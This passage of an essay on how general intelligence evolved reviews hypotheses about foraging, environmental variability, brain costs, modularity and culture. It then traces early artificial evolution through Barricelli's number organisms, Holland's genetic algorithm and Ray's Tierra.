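The anthropologist Katharine Milton proposed in 1981 that the search for fruit selected for larger brains in primates. Leaves are everywhere in a rainforest, but ripe fruit is available only on certain trees at certain times, so an animal that remembers where the trees are and predicts when their fruit will ripen should eat better. Fruit also contains more accessible energy than leaves. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, a larger brain helps an animal find more fruit, which supplies the energy for a still larger brain.

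DeCasien's comparison supports a link between fruit and brain size, but it cannot show whether fruit selected for intelligence or merely supplied the energy for it. If fruit selected for intelligence, larger-brained animals should take more efficient routes to their food. *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter* (Hirsch, Kays and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where four fruit-eating mammals rely mostly on one tree, *Dipteryx oleifera*, for part of the year. Two are monkeys, and the other two, the kinkajou and the coati, are members of the raccoon family with smaller brains. The researchers used drone photographs of the flowering trees to map nearly all the fruit. They then fitted 48 animals with collars that recorded their position every four minutes and their movements every minute, and analysed the data from 42 of them.

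Efficiency was the time an animal spent active in the fruit trees divided by the distance it travelled that day. The last column of the table is the ratio of the reported averages, so it only approximates the daily figures that Hirsch and colleagues analysed.

| Species | Encephalization quotient | Distance per day | Active time in fruit trees per day | Active time per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
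| Capuchin monkey | 4.16 | 3.5 km | 83 min | 24 min |
| Spider monkey | 2.93 | 3.1 km | 119 min | 39 min |
| Kinkajou | 1.87 | 2.9 km | 76 min | 26 min |
| Coati | 1.16 | 3.5 km | 138 min | 39 min |

The monkeys were no more efficient than the other two species. All four clearly knew where they were going, because they visited between 4 and 12 fruit trees a day on average, while simulated animals moving at random found fewer than one. The monkeys also had no advantage in the first two or four hours, which counts against the possibility that they foraged efficiently until they were full and then spent the rest of the day on other things. This is consistent with the anatomy, since brain growth in the higher primates was mainly in the neocortex and cerebellum, while navigation depends largely on the hippocampus, which did not expand.

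Hirsch and colleagues claim to have refuted a key assumption of the fruit hypothesis, but that claim is too strong for a comparison of four species in one forest. They acknowledge that the animals may differ in how fast they eat, how much they get out of each fruit and how much energy they use climbing. Nearly all the fruit that season was also on one kind of tree, so the animals had little need to work out which of many species was ripening where, which is part of the problem Milton described. The study is good evidence that better route planning is not the main benefit of a large brain, but much weaker evidence about memory for times and seasons.

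A more promising version of the foraging hypothesis concerns getting at hidden or protected food, for example by cracking nuts or digging out grubs. Of the four species in Panama, capuchins have the largest relative brain size and are the only ones researchers have seen using tools in the wild. Dunbar and Shultz also accept that inventing new ways to feed goes with larger brains in both birds and primates. In MacLean's tests, species with more varied diets showed more self-control, particularly among primates, while group size made no difference. There are exceptions within species. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* describes a study of pheasants where the birds that did worse on such tests ate a wider range of food.

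The difference between these versions matters for explaining general intelligence. An animal could find fruit with little more than an excellent memory for places, as many food-storing birds do, but one that keeps discovering new kinds of food needs an ability that works on objects its ancestors never handled.

### Which came first, the brain or the bad weather

The cognitive buffer hypothesis comes closest to proposing selection for general intelligence as such. It holds that unpredictable environments favour large brains, which let an animal change its behaviour when its usual food fails or a winter is unusual. Sayol and colleagues found that birds in more variable environments tend to have larger brains for their size, as the hypothesis predicts.

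Fristoe and colleagues separated the hypothesis into two claims: that large brains help animals cope with variation, and that variation caused large brains to evolve. They tested the first using yearly counts of 126 species of North American land birds. Large-brained species kept fairly stable populations in every kind of environment, while the populations of small-brained species fluctuated more where conditions were more variable. The statistical model, which also included lifespan, migration, body size and breeding rate, explained only about 22 per cent of the differences in stability. When the researchers allowed for the effect of crowding on population growth, which they could do for only 27 species, the result was similar but on the edge of statistical significance.

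The second claim is about whether birds evolved large brains before or after moving into variable habitats. The researchers classified 1,288 non-migratory bird species by brain size (small or large) and habitat (stable or variable), then used the birds' family tree to estimate how often lineages had moved between these states. If variable habitats drive the evolution of large brains, small-brained lineages should have become large-brained more often there than in stable habitats. WashU's *Which came first* reports that they did not. Instead, lineages that already had large brains were better at colonizing variable habitats. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2026) reports a similar result from a small simulation, in which large neural networks arose mainly in stable conditions.

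Animals that people have introduced to new places give some independent support to the idea that larger brains help colonizers. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, found that reptiles and amphibians with larger relative brains were more likely to establish themselves in six of the world's seven biological regions. In Australasia the smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food there is too scarce to support an organ that uses so much energy.

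The bird results do not rule out a role for climate in human evolution. They rest on reconstructions of where the birds' ancestors lived, and bird lineages could differ from ours. The anthropologist Richard Potts proposed in 1998 that repeated swings between environments selected for versatility in hominins. His claim concerns one lineage and longer periods than the seasons and years that Fristoe and colleagues measured. But the bird results do show why finding clever animals in difficult environments is weak evidence that the difficulty made them clever. If large brains often evolve first and prove useful in new conditions later, an ability can be general without selection having favoured it for its generality.

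### What a brain costs

Brain tissue uses about 20 times as much energy as other body tissue, according to *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*. An animal with a larger brain has to find that energy every day, even on days when its intelligence doesn't help. A mutation that makes an animal cleverer will therefore disappear if it also makes the animal more likely to starve.

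In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that smaller guts allowed human ancestors to support larger brains. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* explains that gut tissue needs about as much energy as brain tissue, so a smaller gut would free enough energy for a larger brain. An animal can manage with a smaller gut only if its food is easy to digest, so the hypothesis also requires a shift from fibrous plants to richer food such as meat. Guts do not fossilize, but researchers can estimate their size from the shape of the skeleton. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* dates a reduction in gut size to about two million years ago, around when *Homo erectus* appears with a larger brain and smaller teeth.

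The guppies that Alexander Kotrschal's team bred for large brains also had smaller guts, but this trade-off does not seem to be a general rule. In 2011 Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared organs across mammals and found that, after accounting for body fat, species with larger brains did not have smaller guts.

Isler and van Schaik had already proposed a broader account in 2009, the expensive-brain hypothesis. It holds that a lineage can evolve a larger brain if it takes in more energy or uses less on something else, such as another organ, growth or reproduction. The gut is only one of several places where energy could be saved. This makes the hypothesis easier to reconcile with the evidence but harder to refute, because a species that has not reduced its energy use in one area may have done so in another.

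Reduced reproduction is probably the saving that matters most for explaining why intelligence is rare. A large brain takes a long time to grow and to fill with useful experience, so an animal with one may die before it breeds. Let *s* be the yearly chance of survival, *a* the age at first breeding and *b* the number of offspring per year from then on. Expected lifetime offspring are then *b* × *sᵃ* / (1 − *s*). Suppose a larger brain delays first breeding from age one to three but reduces the yearly risk of death by a fifth.

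The larger brain benefits an animal that normally has a 10 per cent risk of dying each year. Its risk falls to 8 per cent, and its lifetime offspring rise from 9*b* to about 9.7*b*. For an animal with a 60 per cent risk, the same proportional reduction lowers the risk to 48 per cent, but lifetime offspring fall from 0.67*b* to 0.29*b* because so few live to the age of three. Delaying breeding is even worse in a growing population, because offspring born earlier start breeding sooner. Mice and most small birds are roughly in the second position. Intelligence would save many of them from an early death, but too few would reach breeding age to make up for the delay.

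Many birds that live in harsh places all year have large brains, but Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, point to exceptions such as grouse. As Fristoe explains in WashU's *Big brains or big guts* (2019), the small-brained species eat fibrous food that they can find even in winter, which takes a large gut to digest, and they have many young every year, so their numbers recover quickly after a disaster. Large-brained species cannot live this way, because they put more time into fewer offspring. The same harsh environment can therefore favour either strategy, and which one a lineage adopts may depend on the traits it had when it arrived.

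Humans are an extreme case of the slow strategy. Chimpanzee brains reach adult size between the ages of two and five, while brain scans suggest that human brains keep growing until about twelve. Human children could hardly survive such slow growth unless adults fed and protected them for years, and in this respect social life may have mattered more as a source of food than as a source of rivals.

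### Putting the pressures in one model

In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to compare the proposed pressures directly, using a mathematical model that predicts brain size in kilograms. As González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the model, each simulated female's energy supply depends on her body size and skills. As she grows, her genes determine how much energy goes to her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The brain uses part of its share to learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy. She uses these skills on four kinds of challenge: getting food alone, getting it with a partner, outwitting another individual, or joining a partner to outwit another pair.

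González-Forero and Gardner then searched for the mixture of challenges that produced adult brains and bodies closest to those of real species. For *Homo sapiens*, the best match was 60 per cent ecological (getting food alone), 30 per cent cooperative and 10 per cent competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. For Neanderthals, it was 80 per cent ecological and 20 per cent cooperative.

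These figures are the proportions of challenges that make the model fit, not measures of how much each pressure contributed to brain growth. In the model, more cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on her partner's skills and save the energy a larger brain would use. Competition started arms races, but the energy needed for brain tissue kept them from settling at human brain and body sizes. Brains reached human size only when ecological challenges were common and learning remained useful at high levels of skill, which might happen if there is always more to learn from other people.

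The model gives foraging a larger role than the social hypotheses do, but this result depends on what the model includes. In it, skill affects only how much energy an individual obtains. Skill cannot win her a mate, protect her from an attack or raise her rank, the benefits a supporter of Humphrey's view would mention first. Researchers also have no independent record of how extinct hominins divided their time.

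González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, reanalysed the model and found that selection in it acts directly only on the number of ovarian follicles nearly ready to release an egg, which determines fertility, and not on brain size or skill. In the model, human brain size is a by-product of selection for fertility, because genetic changes that increase follicle numbers later in life also tend to increase brain size. This connection appears only when females have to solve demanding ecological problems and learning continues to be useful.

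Much of this follows from how the model defines fitness. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so only follicles could be under direct selection. The brain is still useful because it obtains the energy that follicles need to grow, and many biologists would describe that as selection for a useful brain acting through fertility. The more substantial result is that development limits what selection can produce. Towards the end of the simulated human trajectory, slightly smaller brains would have raised fitness, but they did not evolve because no gene in the model controls brain size independently of everything else.

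The model reproduces the adult sizes of several hominin species and a long childhood, but other results are less realistic. Simulated Neanderthal brains reach full size much earlier than in the fossil record, and simulated *Homo habilis* brains fluctuate between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling. González-Forero accepts that he has shown how human brain size could have evolved but has not established that it evolved this way.

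His most relevant finding for whether evolution would produce such brains again is that the outcome can depend on the ancestors' body size. Under the same mixture of challenges that led to human-sized brains, a lineage whose ancestors had small bodies lost its brain. Starting size made no such difference when every challenge was ecological. If real evolution works similarly, even the right environment might produce intelligence only in a lineage that already had the right kind of body.

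## General minds, specialised modules and culture in the debate since the 1990s

A larger brain could hold more special-purpose skills, or it could be better at learning in general, and measurements of skulls and energy use cannot show which. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about which description fits the human mind, and more recently about which fits the minds of other animals. Some think the brain only partly explains human versatility, because people get much of it from what they learn from one another.

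### The case against a general learner

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists treated the mind as a general-purpose learning device that gets nearly all its content from experience. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argued that natural selection could not have produced such a mind. They expected the mind to consist largely of specialised mechanisms, usually called modules, for tasks such as choosing food, recognising relatives and detecting cheats.

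Part of their case is that when two problems need different solutions, two specialised mechanisms will usually solve them more efficiently than one compromise. Vervet monkeys climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand on their hind legs to look for a snake. They have a different alarm call for each predator, because monkeys that heard the same call for all three would not know how to respond.

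Cosmides and Tooby also make the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. A learner has to know when it has made a mistake, but what counts as a mistake varies too much for one general lesson to cover, even about how to treat a brother. A woman who has sex with her brother reduces her expected number of healthy descendants, but if she refuses to help him, he may pass on fewer copies of her genes.

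Some useful rules also can't be learned from experience within one lifetime. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when *C* < *r* × *B*, where *C* is the helper's loss in offspring, *B* is the relative's gain and *r* is how closely they are related. For a full brother *r* is one half, so a sister should help him only if he gains more than twice what she loses. She can't learn this by observation, and her family are unreliable teachers because their genes benefit from different rules. Her brother's genes do best if she helps whenever he gains more than half what she loses, and her mother's do best if she helps whenever he gains more than she loses. Natural selection can arrive at the right rule because it acts on the results of different rules over thousands of generations.

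The third difficulty is combinatorial explosion. An animal with ten possible actions can combine them into 100,000 sequences of five. If it has no built-in sense of which are relevant, it could starve before finding a useful one.

These arguments are good ones against a mind with no built-in content, but weaker against a general learner with some inborn preferences, and Cosmides and Tooby accept that general mechanisms could have evolved among specialised ones. The conclusion that there must be as many mechanisms as kinds of mistake also goes too far. One learning mechanism could respond to hunger, pain and disgust, just as one thermostat design can control an oven or a freezer.

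Their argument about new problems has a similar gap. They point out that selection cannot prepare an animal for a problem its ancestors never met. This is true of any particular problem, but a species can regularly meet unfamiliar ones. The fruit flies that Mery and Kawecki bred became better learners because the safe fruit kept changing between generations.

### Fixed goals and flexible methods

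Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, agree that humans could not have evolved as purely general problem solvers. They argue that evolution supplied the goals and left the methods open. A hungry child could do any number of things, but hunger directs its attention to actions that might bring food, and it learns from feeling full that one of them worked. The child might cry for a parent, copy someone who is eating, or make a plan. Evolution did not have to specify any of these methods in advance, because the same inborn signal can reward all of them.

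This proposal suggests why general intelligence and goal-directed behaviour might have evolved together. An animal that can pursue an outcome by any available means can use a general ability to find those means, and an animal with that ability needs goals to apply it to. However, hunger could also train a habit rather than goal-directed behaviour.

Chiappe and MacDonald's best animal example is the raven. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some ravens got it by pulling up a length of string, holding it down with a foot and pulling again. Heinrich credited them with insight because they succeeded soon after seeing the problem, without much trial and error. He may have been too generous, because in 2010 Alex Taylor and colleagues found that New Caledonian crows did much worse at a similar task when they could not see the food getting closer, which suggests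 that this sight had been rewarding each pull. Even so, wild ravens rarely find meat hanging from a string, so the ones that solved the problem were combining familiar movements in a new way.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "module". The philosopher Jerry Fodor used it in 1983 for fast, automatic systems that cannot use information from the rest of the mind. Optical illusions are the standard example, because two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, reply that evolutionary psychologists use the word to mean functional specialisation. In this broader sense, a mechanism for dealing with unfamiliar problems could count as a module too. Whether the same ability helps an animal with many different problems is a more useful question than what counts as a module, and researchers can test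 it.

### General ability in mice and primates

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a number called *g*, which they calculate from a person's scores on many tests. If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, then *g* accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n* of the variation in scores. With ten tests and correlations of one third, *g* accounts for 40 per cent, about the usual figure for humans.

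Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence for general intelligence in other animals. The evidence is strongest in mice. In a common set of five tests, mice learn to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, find their way through a maze, tell smells apart and swim to a hidden platform. In most studies, *g* accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in performance.

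These figures are less impressive than they sound. The formula would give 20 per cent even for five unrelated tests, and chance correlations in a sample of forty mice would push the figure higher. A result of 35 per cent implies an average correlation of only about 0.19, so a mouse's score on one test would predict less than 4 per cent of the variation in another. (The underlying abilities may be more closely related, since luck and mood also affect each score.) Repeated findings of the pattern are better evidence than the percentage in any one study, although many of the studies came from a single laboratory and one test of 60 mice found no general factor.

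Follow-up experiments make it more likely that *g* in mice reflects intelligence. Mice with high *g* scores also did better on separate reasoning tests, such as ruling out familiar items to work out what an unfamiliar one meant. Training the working memory of mice, which holds information while an animal uses it, raised their *g*. A study of 43 mice, with 21 other measurements, found that differences in fear, general activity or physical ability did not explain the result.

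The evidence within primate species is more mixed. William Hopkins and colleagues tested 99 chimpanzees on 13 tasks and found a general factor, with inherited differences accounting for about half of the variation in it. Esther Herrmann and colleagues had used nearly the same tasks with 106 chimpanzees and found two separate factors. The results may differ because Herrmann's team decided before the analysis which tasks belonged together, and Hopkins's team did not.

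Comparisons between species show stronger correlations. Simon Reader and colleagues collected reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. A single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, which implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the five measures. Burkart and colleagues call this factor *G* to distinguish it from the one that describes differences between individuals. Species with higher *G* also tended to have larger brains. The correlation is probably higher than in mice partly because species averages are less affected by chance, and because apes and lemurs differ far more than two laboratory mice do.

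*G* could in principle be the sum of many modules that happened to evolve together. Burkart and colleagues think this is unlikely, because separate modules should follow each species' own way of life and produce a different ranking of species for each ability. That is reasonable, but a long childhood or a rich diet might let a species support many modules at once, which would also produce a consistent ranking. Better evidence would come from training animals to solve one kind of problem and testing whether they can apply the solution to another kind. Burkart and colleagues recommend this test and say that nobody had yet used it to check *g* in rodents or primates.

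### Skills that only look innate

A quick, effortless ability may be an inborn module or the result of practice, though people often assume it is inborn. Burkart and colleagues therefore distinguish *primary modules*, which evolution supplies, from *secondary modules*, which an individual learns and then makes automatic. Young cats respond to small moving objects with hunting movements, which is probably a primary module. A student who no longer has to think about the steps of an algebraic equation has acquired a secondary module. Immediately seeing a stick as a possible tool is also a secondary module in chimpanzees, since those in some communities do it and genetically similar chimpanzees elsewhere do not.

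Researchers can tell learned behaviour from inherited behaviour by having another species, or another population of the same species, raise the young. Behaviour that an animal shares with its foster family but not with its biological parents must be learned.

The distinction also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Individuals who practise different skills may be good at different things, even if they all learned them using the same general ability. Burkart and colleagues suggest this as one reason why some studies find no general factor, *g*. This could be true, but then the absence of *g* would not count against general intelligence, even though its presence would count in favour. They need independent evidence that the animals in those studies had different opportunities to practise.

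The journal published 28 commentaries on the article. Amici, Call and Aureli (2017), in *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules*, agreed that animals probably have both, and considered the distinction between the two kinds of module essential. Hauser (2017), in *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings*, objected that the proposal wrongly treats minds as either modular or general, modules as inflexible, and animals as purely modular. The first objection seems unfair, because Burkart and colleagues conclude that minds combine both. The second is stronger, because they mostly use "module" in Fodor's narrow sense, which makes anything flexible look like evidence for general intelligence.

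Martins and Di Paolo also rejected a strict choice between modules and *G*. They cite the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects areas involved in language, which they regard as a discontinuity in the evolution of the brain. If they are right, the range of the human mind might come from both a general improvement and a few specific changes in wiring.

### Why learning from others might favour a general mind

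General ability helps an animal only once the animal has used it to learn something. This is a central point of *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023), by Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind. A more flexible animal has more possible things to try, most of them useless, so it benefits from its flexibility only if it has enough time and opportunity to find the useful ones.

Suppose again that an animal has ten possible actions and can get some food only through the right sequence of five. At 20 sequences a day, it would need almost 14 years to try them all. If each correct step brought its own reward, it would need at most 50 attempts. If it could watch a companion perform the first three steps, it would have only 100 sequences left to try, which would take five days. The puzzle box that bumblebees learned to open only with the help of a trained bee is a simple case of this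 problem, since its first step brought no reward.

Burkart and colleagues use this advantage to explain why some lineages evolved general intelligence when others did not. A larger brain uses energy every day, but the useful skills it produces depend on what its owner happens to discover. It produces them more reliably in a species whose young stay close to experienced adults. A young orangutan that avoids objects it has not seen its mother handle has far fewer things to investigate. It is also copying an animal that has survived and reproduced, which is some evidence that her habits work. Social learning can therefore solve much of the problem of combinatorial explosion without a separate module for each task, although it would not help a girl work out how much to sacrifice for her brother.

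This is the cultural intelligence hypothesis in its broad form. Other commentators preferred the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which emphasises unpredictable environments, and they pointed to octopuses. Most octopuses live only a year or two and never meet their parents, yet they solve a variety of problems. This shows that some kinds of flexible behaviour do not require learning from others, although octopuses have a far narrower range of skills than humans.

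### What children do better than apes

Under a narrower version of the hypothesis, humans evolved special abilities for learning from others and built the rest of their intelligence on them. Herrmann's team tested this in 2007 with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Each took 16 tests, some of which covered space, quantities and causes, such as following a reward as the experimenter moved it. Others covered copying a solution, communicating, or understanding what someone else was looking at or trying to do.

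| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tests | about 74% | about 36% | about 33% |

If human intelligence began with a general improvement, the children should have been ahead of the apes on the physical tests as well. They had a large advantage only on the social tests, as the narrower hypothesis predicts. One weakness of the comparison is that the experimenters were human, so the children were learning from their own species while the apes were not, which would matter much more in the social tests. The comparison also cannot show that the social skills are inborn, because children of that age have had two years of people pointing at things and talking to them.

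### How knowledge and brains could drive each other

Many animals learn from one another, so the cultural account still has to explain why only humans accumulated so much knowledge. In 2018 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues published a computer model in which each individual's brain size limits how much useful knowledge it can hold. A larger brain raises the risk of death and more knowledge lowers it. Individuals can learn by themselves or from others, and populations with more knowledge can support more members. This creates a feedback loop in which having more to learn favours larger brains, which let the population hold more knowledge for the next generation to learn.

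The loop took off only under a narrow range of conditions. Individuals had to copy accurately and live where knowledge brought large benefits, and no small group could monopolise reproduction. A much simpler calculation shows why accurate copying matters so much. If each generation retains a fraction *t* of what the last one knew and adds one discovery, its knowledge settles at 1 / (1 − *t*) discoveries. Retaining half gives 2, 90 per cent gives 10, and 99 per cent gives 100, so a small improvement in copying adds far more knowledge when copying is already nearly perfect.

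This could explain why other species have not crossed the threshold. An animal that copies slightly better than its companions gains little if none of them knows anything complicated. Humans may have crossed the threshold because several changes happened to support one another. Burkart and colleagues emphasise that human mothers had help raising children. The helpers brought food, and they also gave a child more people to copy and, eventually, more teachers. The account also fits González-Forero and Gardner's model, in which brains reached human size only if learning remained useful at high levels of skill.

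The weakness of Muthukrishna's model is that its main connections, including the benefit of knowledge and the danger of a large brain, are assumptions. The model shows that the feedback could work and under what conditions. Archaeological evidence is needed to determine whether early humans met those conditions.

### A general gain in capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, attribute human intelligence to an increase in how much information the brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reject the idea that any special ability, social or otherwise, set humans apart. They argue that theories that begin with one ability have trouble explaining the others. An adaptation for grammar would not explain mathematics, and one for understanding other people would not explain tool use. Children also have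 to learn nearly all the skills that distinguish humans from apes.

Their theory predicts that other species should have some success at tasks thought to be uniquely human, that humans should do better at basic tasks such as remembering a sequence, and that a modest gain in capacity can produce abilities that look completely new. To see how the third could happen, suppose one animal keeps each item in mind with a probability of 80 per cent and another with 95 per cent. They look similar on a task with one item, but on a task that requires ten, the first succeeds 11 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. With twenty items, the figures are about 1 and 36 per cent, and an observer might well conclude that only the second animal has the ability.

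Experiments on copying fit this pattern. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first one or two stages of a puzzle box from others, but only three- and four-year-old children copied the three-stage solution. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that the amount of information limited the animals, rather than an inability to imitate. They also suggest a plausible biological mechanism. The human brain produces cortical neurons for longer before birth than other primates' brains do, and selection could extend that period through fairly small genetic changes.

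Children and chimpanzees scored equally on Herrmann's physical tests, which is awkward for this theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that a child of two and a half does not yet have an adult's capacity, and that the children did better on the social tests because the experimenters were human. That would explain the results, but it would also make the comparison poor evidence for either side.

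Their proposal is compatible with much of the cultural account, as they acknowledge. More capacity would let people copy longer and more complicated procedures, which accumulating knowledge requires. But capacity alone does not explain where the knowledge came from, or why selection kept increasing capacity in only one lineage.

### Why nothing else has it

Arold (2020), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, asks why no other species has human-like intelligence if it is so useful. He defines this intelligence narrowly, as the kind that makes advanced technological societies possible. He goes through the usual obstacles and finds none sufficient to explain its absence in other species. Changing environments are common. The human brain is roughly an enlarged primate brain, and changing the activity of a single gene in mice produces a primate-like increase in the cells that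 give rise to neurons. Animals can find more energy in several ways, and a cleverer animal is better at finding it. Even powered flight, which required changes throughout the body, evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats.

Arold infers that human-like intelligence is usually a disadvantage and that selection therefore removes it. He suggests that the emotional and social complexity it requires also harms individuals, their groups and their surroundings. A trait that supports billions of people with farming and medicine could still have been a burden to small bands of early humans, so human success today does not refute his view.

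But he is too quick to extend his conclusions about each obstacle to all of them together. If intelligence of this kind required five conditions, and a lineage had an independent one in ten chance of meeting each, only one lineage in 100,000 would meet them all. Arold recognises this possibility and says that nobody can yet calculate the combined probability. The cultural account also explains the absence of parallels without assuming a hidden disadvantage, since accurate copying, large brains and long childhoods may each bring only modest benefits until they occur together. It is the better explanation for now, mainly because it identifies which conditions other species lacked.

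### The brain, the culture or both

Researchers can separate the contributions of brain and culture by changing one while keeping the other fixed. Raising apes among people partly tests what culture does for a different brain. The bonobo Kanzi matched a young child at interpreting new sentences but did not catch up with older children. His brain evidently limited what he could gain from a human upbringing.

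There is also evidence of how people fare without the right cultural knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of starvation and exhaustion at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. They had eaten nardoo, a local fern, but apparently without the preparation that makes it safe. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The men's general intelligence did not quickly replace what generations of Yandruwandha had learned, although all three were weakened and this was not a controlled experiment.

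Culture can also change how well people think. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2008 that speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without exact number words, could match a quantity of objects they could see but made more mistakes when they had to remember it. Their brains have the same capacity as anyone else's, but they lack an invention that makes exact quantities easier to keep in mind.

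Human generality therefore seems to depend on both the individual brain and culture. The brain gives each person the ability to learn almost anything within one lifetime, which no amount of teaching has given an ape. Most of what people do with that ability, including mathematics and aircraft, comes from culture, and nobody could invent it alone. How much each contributed to the original increase in generality is still unclear. It would help to test young children and apes repeatedly as they grow, using experimenters who don't give either group an advantage. If general learning capacity came first, children should pull ahead on every kind of task as the amount of information increases. If special social abilities came first, children should lead in learning from others well before they lead in other tasks.

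To repeat the evolution of general intelligence, a simulation may have to evolve a population of individuals that copy each other accurately and have something worth copying, rather than one clever individual. Developers of language models avoid much of this work by starting with what people have already written.

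## Evolution inside computers, 1953 to 2003

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought about breeding intelligent machines before anyone had tried it. In his 1950 essay on whether machines can think, he proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The first attempt would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution. The design of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the design correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can see why a machine fails doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation.

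In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli began experiments on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to see what evolution would do without a breeder who, like Turing's experimenter, knows what he wants. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes his work and repeats some of it. His organisms were whole numbers in a row of 512 cells. In each generation a number moves as many cells as its value, right if positive and left if negative. A number on its own leaves only one copy. But if it lands where another number stood in the previous generation, it also leaves a copy in the cell reached by moving from its starting point by the other number's value. For example, a 5 in cell 10 moves to cell 15. If cell 15 held −3, a second 5 appears in cell 7, three cells to the left of cell 10. When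 two numbers arrive in the same cell, they may destroy each other or produce a new number, which serves as a mutation.

Groups of numbers that could multiply only together soon formed. Some repaired themselves after damage, some exchanged parts, and some were parasites that multiplied only beside a host. Evolution stopped producing new forms when the rules were the same everywhere, but it continued for longer when Barricelli used different rules in different patches. He also decided that his organisms needed "some toy bricks to play with". When two of them competed for the same place, he treated their numbers as strategies for a simple game called TacTix and let the winner reproduce. Later generations played better.

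### Holland's genetic algorithm

The method most programmers now use, the genetic algorithm, comes from John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, who set it out in a 1975 book. It keeps a population of strings, usually of ones and zeros, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. In a simple example, the strings have six bits and a string's fitness score is the number of ones.

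| String | Score | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|
| 110100 | 3 | 30% |
| 011011 | 4 | 40% |
| 000100 | 1 | 10% |
| 101000 | 2 | 20% |

The average score is 2.5. The algorithm draws four parents, with chances in proportion to their scores. Suppose it draws 110100 once, 011011 twice and 101000 once. It pairs 110100 with 011011, cuts both after the third bit and swaps the ends, a step called crossover, which gives 110011 and 011100. It cuts the other pair after the second bit, which gives 011000 and 101011. The four offspring score 4, 3, 2 and 4, so the average has risen to 3.25. Crossover only moved the ones around, so the whole rise came from selection. Finally, the algorithm flips a few bits at random. If it flips the third bit of 110011, the result is 111011, which scores 5, higher than anything in the first generation.

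Holland explained the method's success by how short patterns of bits spread. A pattern whose carriers score above average spreads at the usual rate, its share multiplied by *w* / *W*, except when crossover breaks it up. A string of six bits can be cut in five places, so crossover separates two neighbouring bits one time in five and always separates the first from the last. The algorithm therefore tends to collect short, useful patterns and combine them. But each pattern has to be useful on its own, and in Hinton and Nowlan's all-or-nothing problem no part of the solution is.

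### Programs that copied themselves

A genetic algorithm copies the strings itself and picks the parents by a fixed score. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that this kind of selection could never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms cannot find their own ways to succeed. He therefore built Tierra, a world in which the organisms were programs that had to copy themselves. They competed for memory, which served as living space, and for processor time, which served as energy.

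Ordinary computer code evolves poorly because almost any random change breaks it. Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions, in which a program finds a place in memory by searching for a pattern instead of giving an exact address. His first creature was 80 instructions long and did nothing except reproduce. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one location from the other to get its length, and reserved a block of memory that size. It then copied itself into the block one instruction at a time and released the copy as a separate creature. The first copy took 839 steps, and each later copy took 813.

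The system gave every creature a short turn on the processor, and nobody scored the creatures. When the memory, which held 60,000 instructions, was about 80 per cent full, the system began deleting creatures, usually starting with the oldest, though creatures that made many errors moved towards the front of the deletion queue. It also changed bits at random, throughout the memory and during copying.

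Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. A change to one bit of instruction 42 could turn the pattern that marked the start of the copying routine into the one that marked a creature's end. The mutant then measured its length as 45 and produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring survived because a Tierran program could run its neighbour's code, though it could not overwrite it. When a 45-instruction creature searched for a copying routine, it found and used one in a nearby host. Where short programs had an advantage, the parasites outbred their hosts until hosts became scarce. Then the parasites died off and the hosts recovered.

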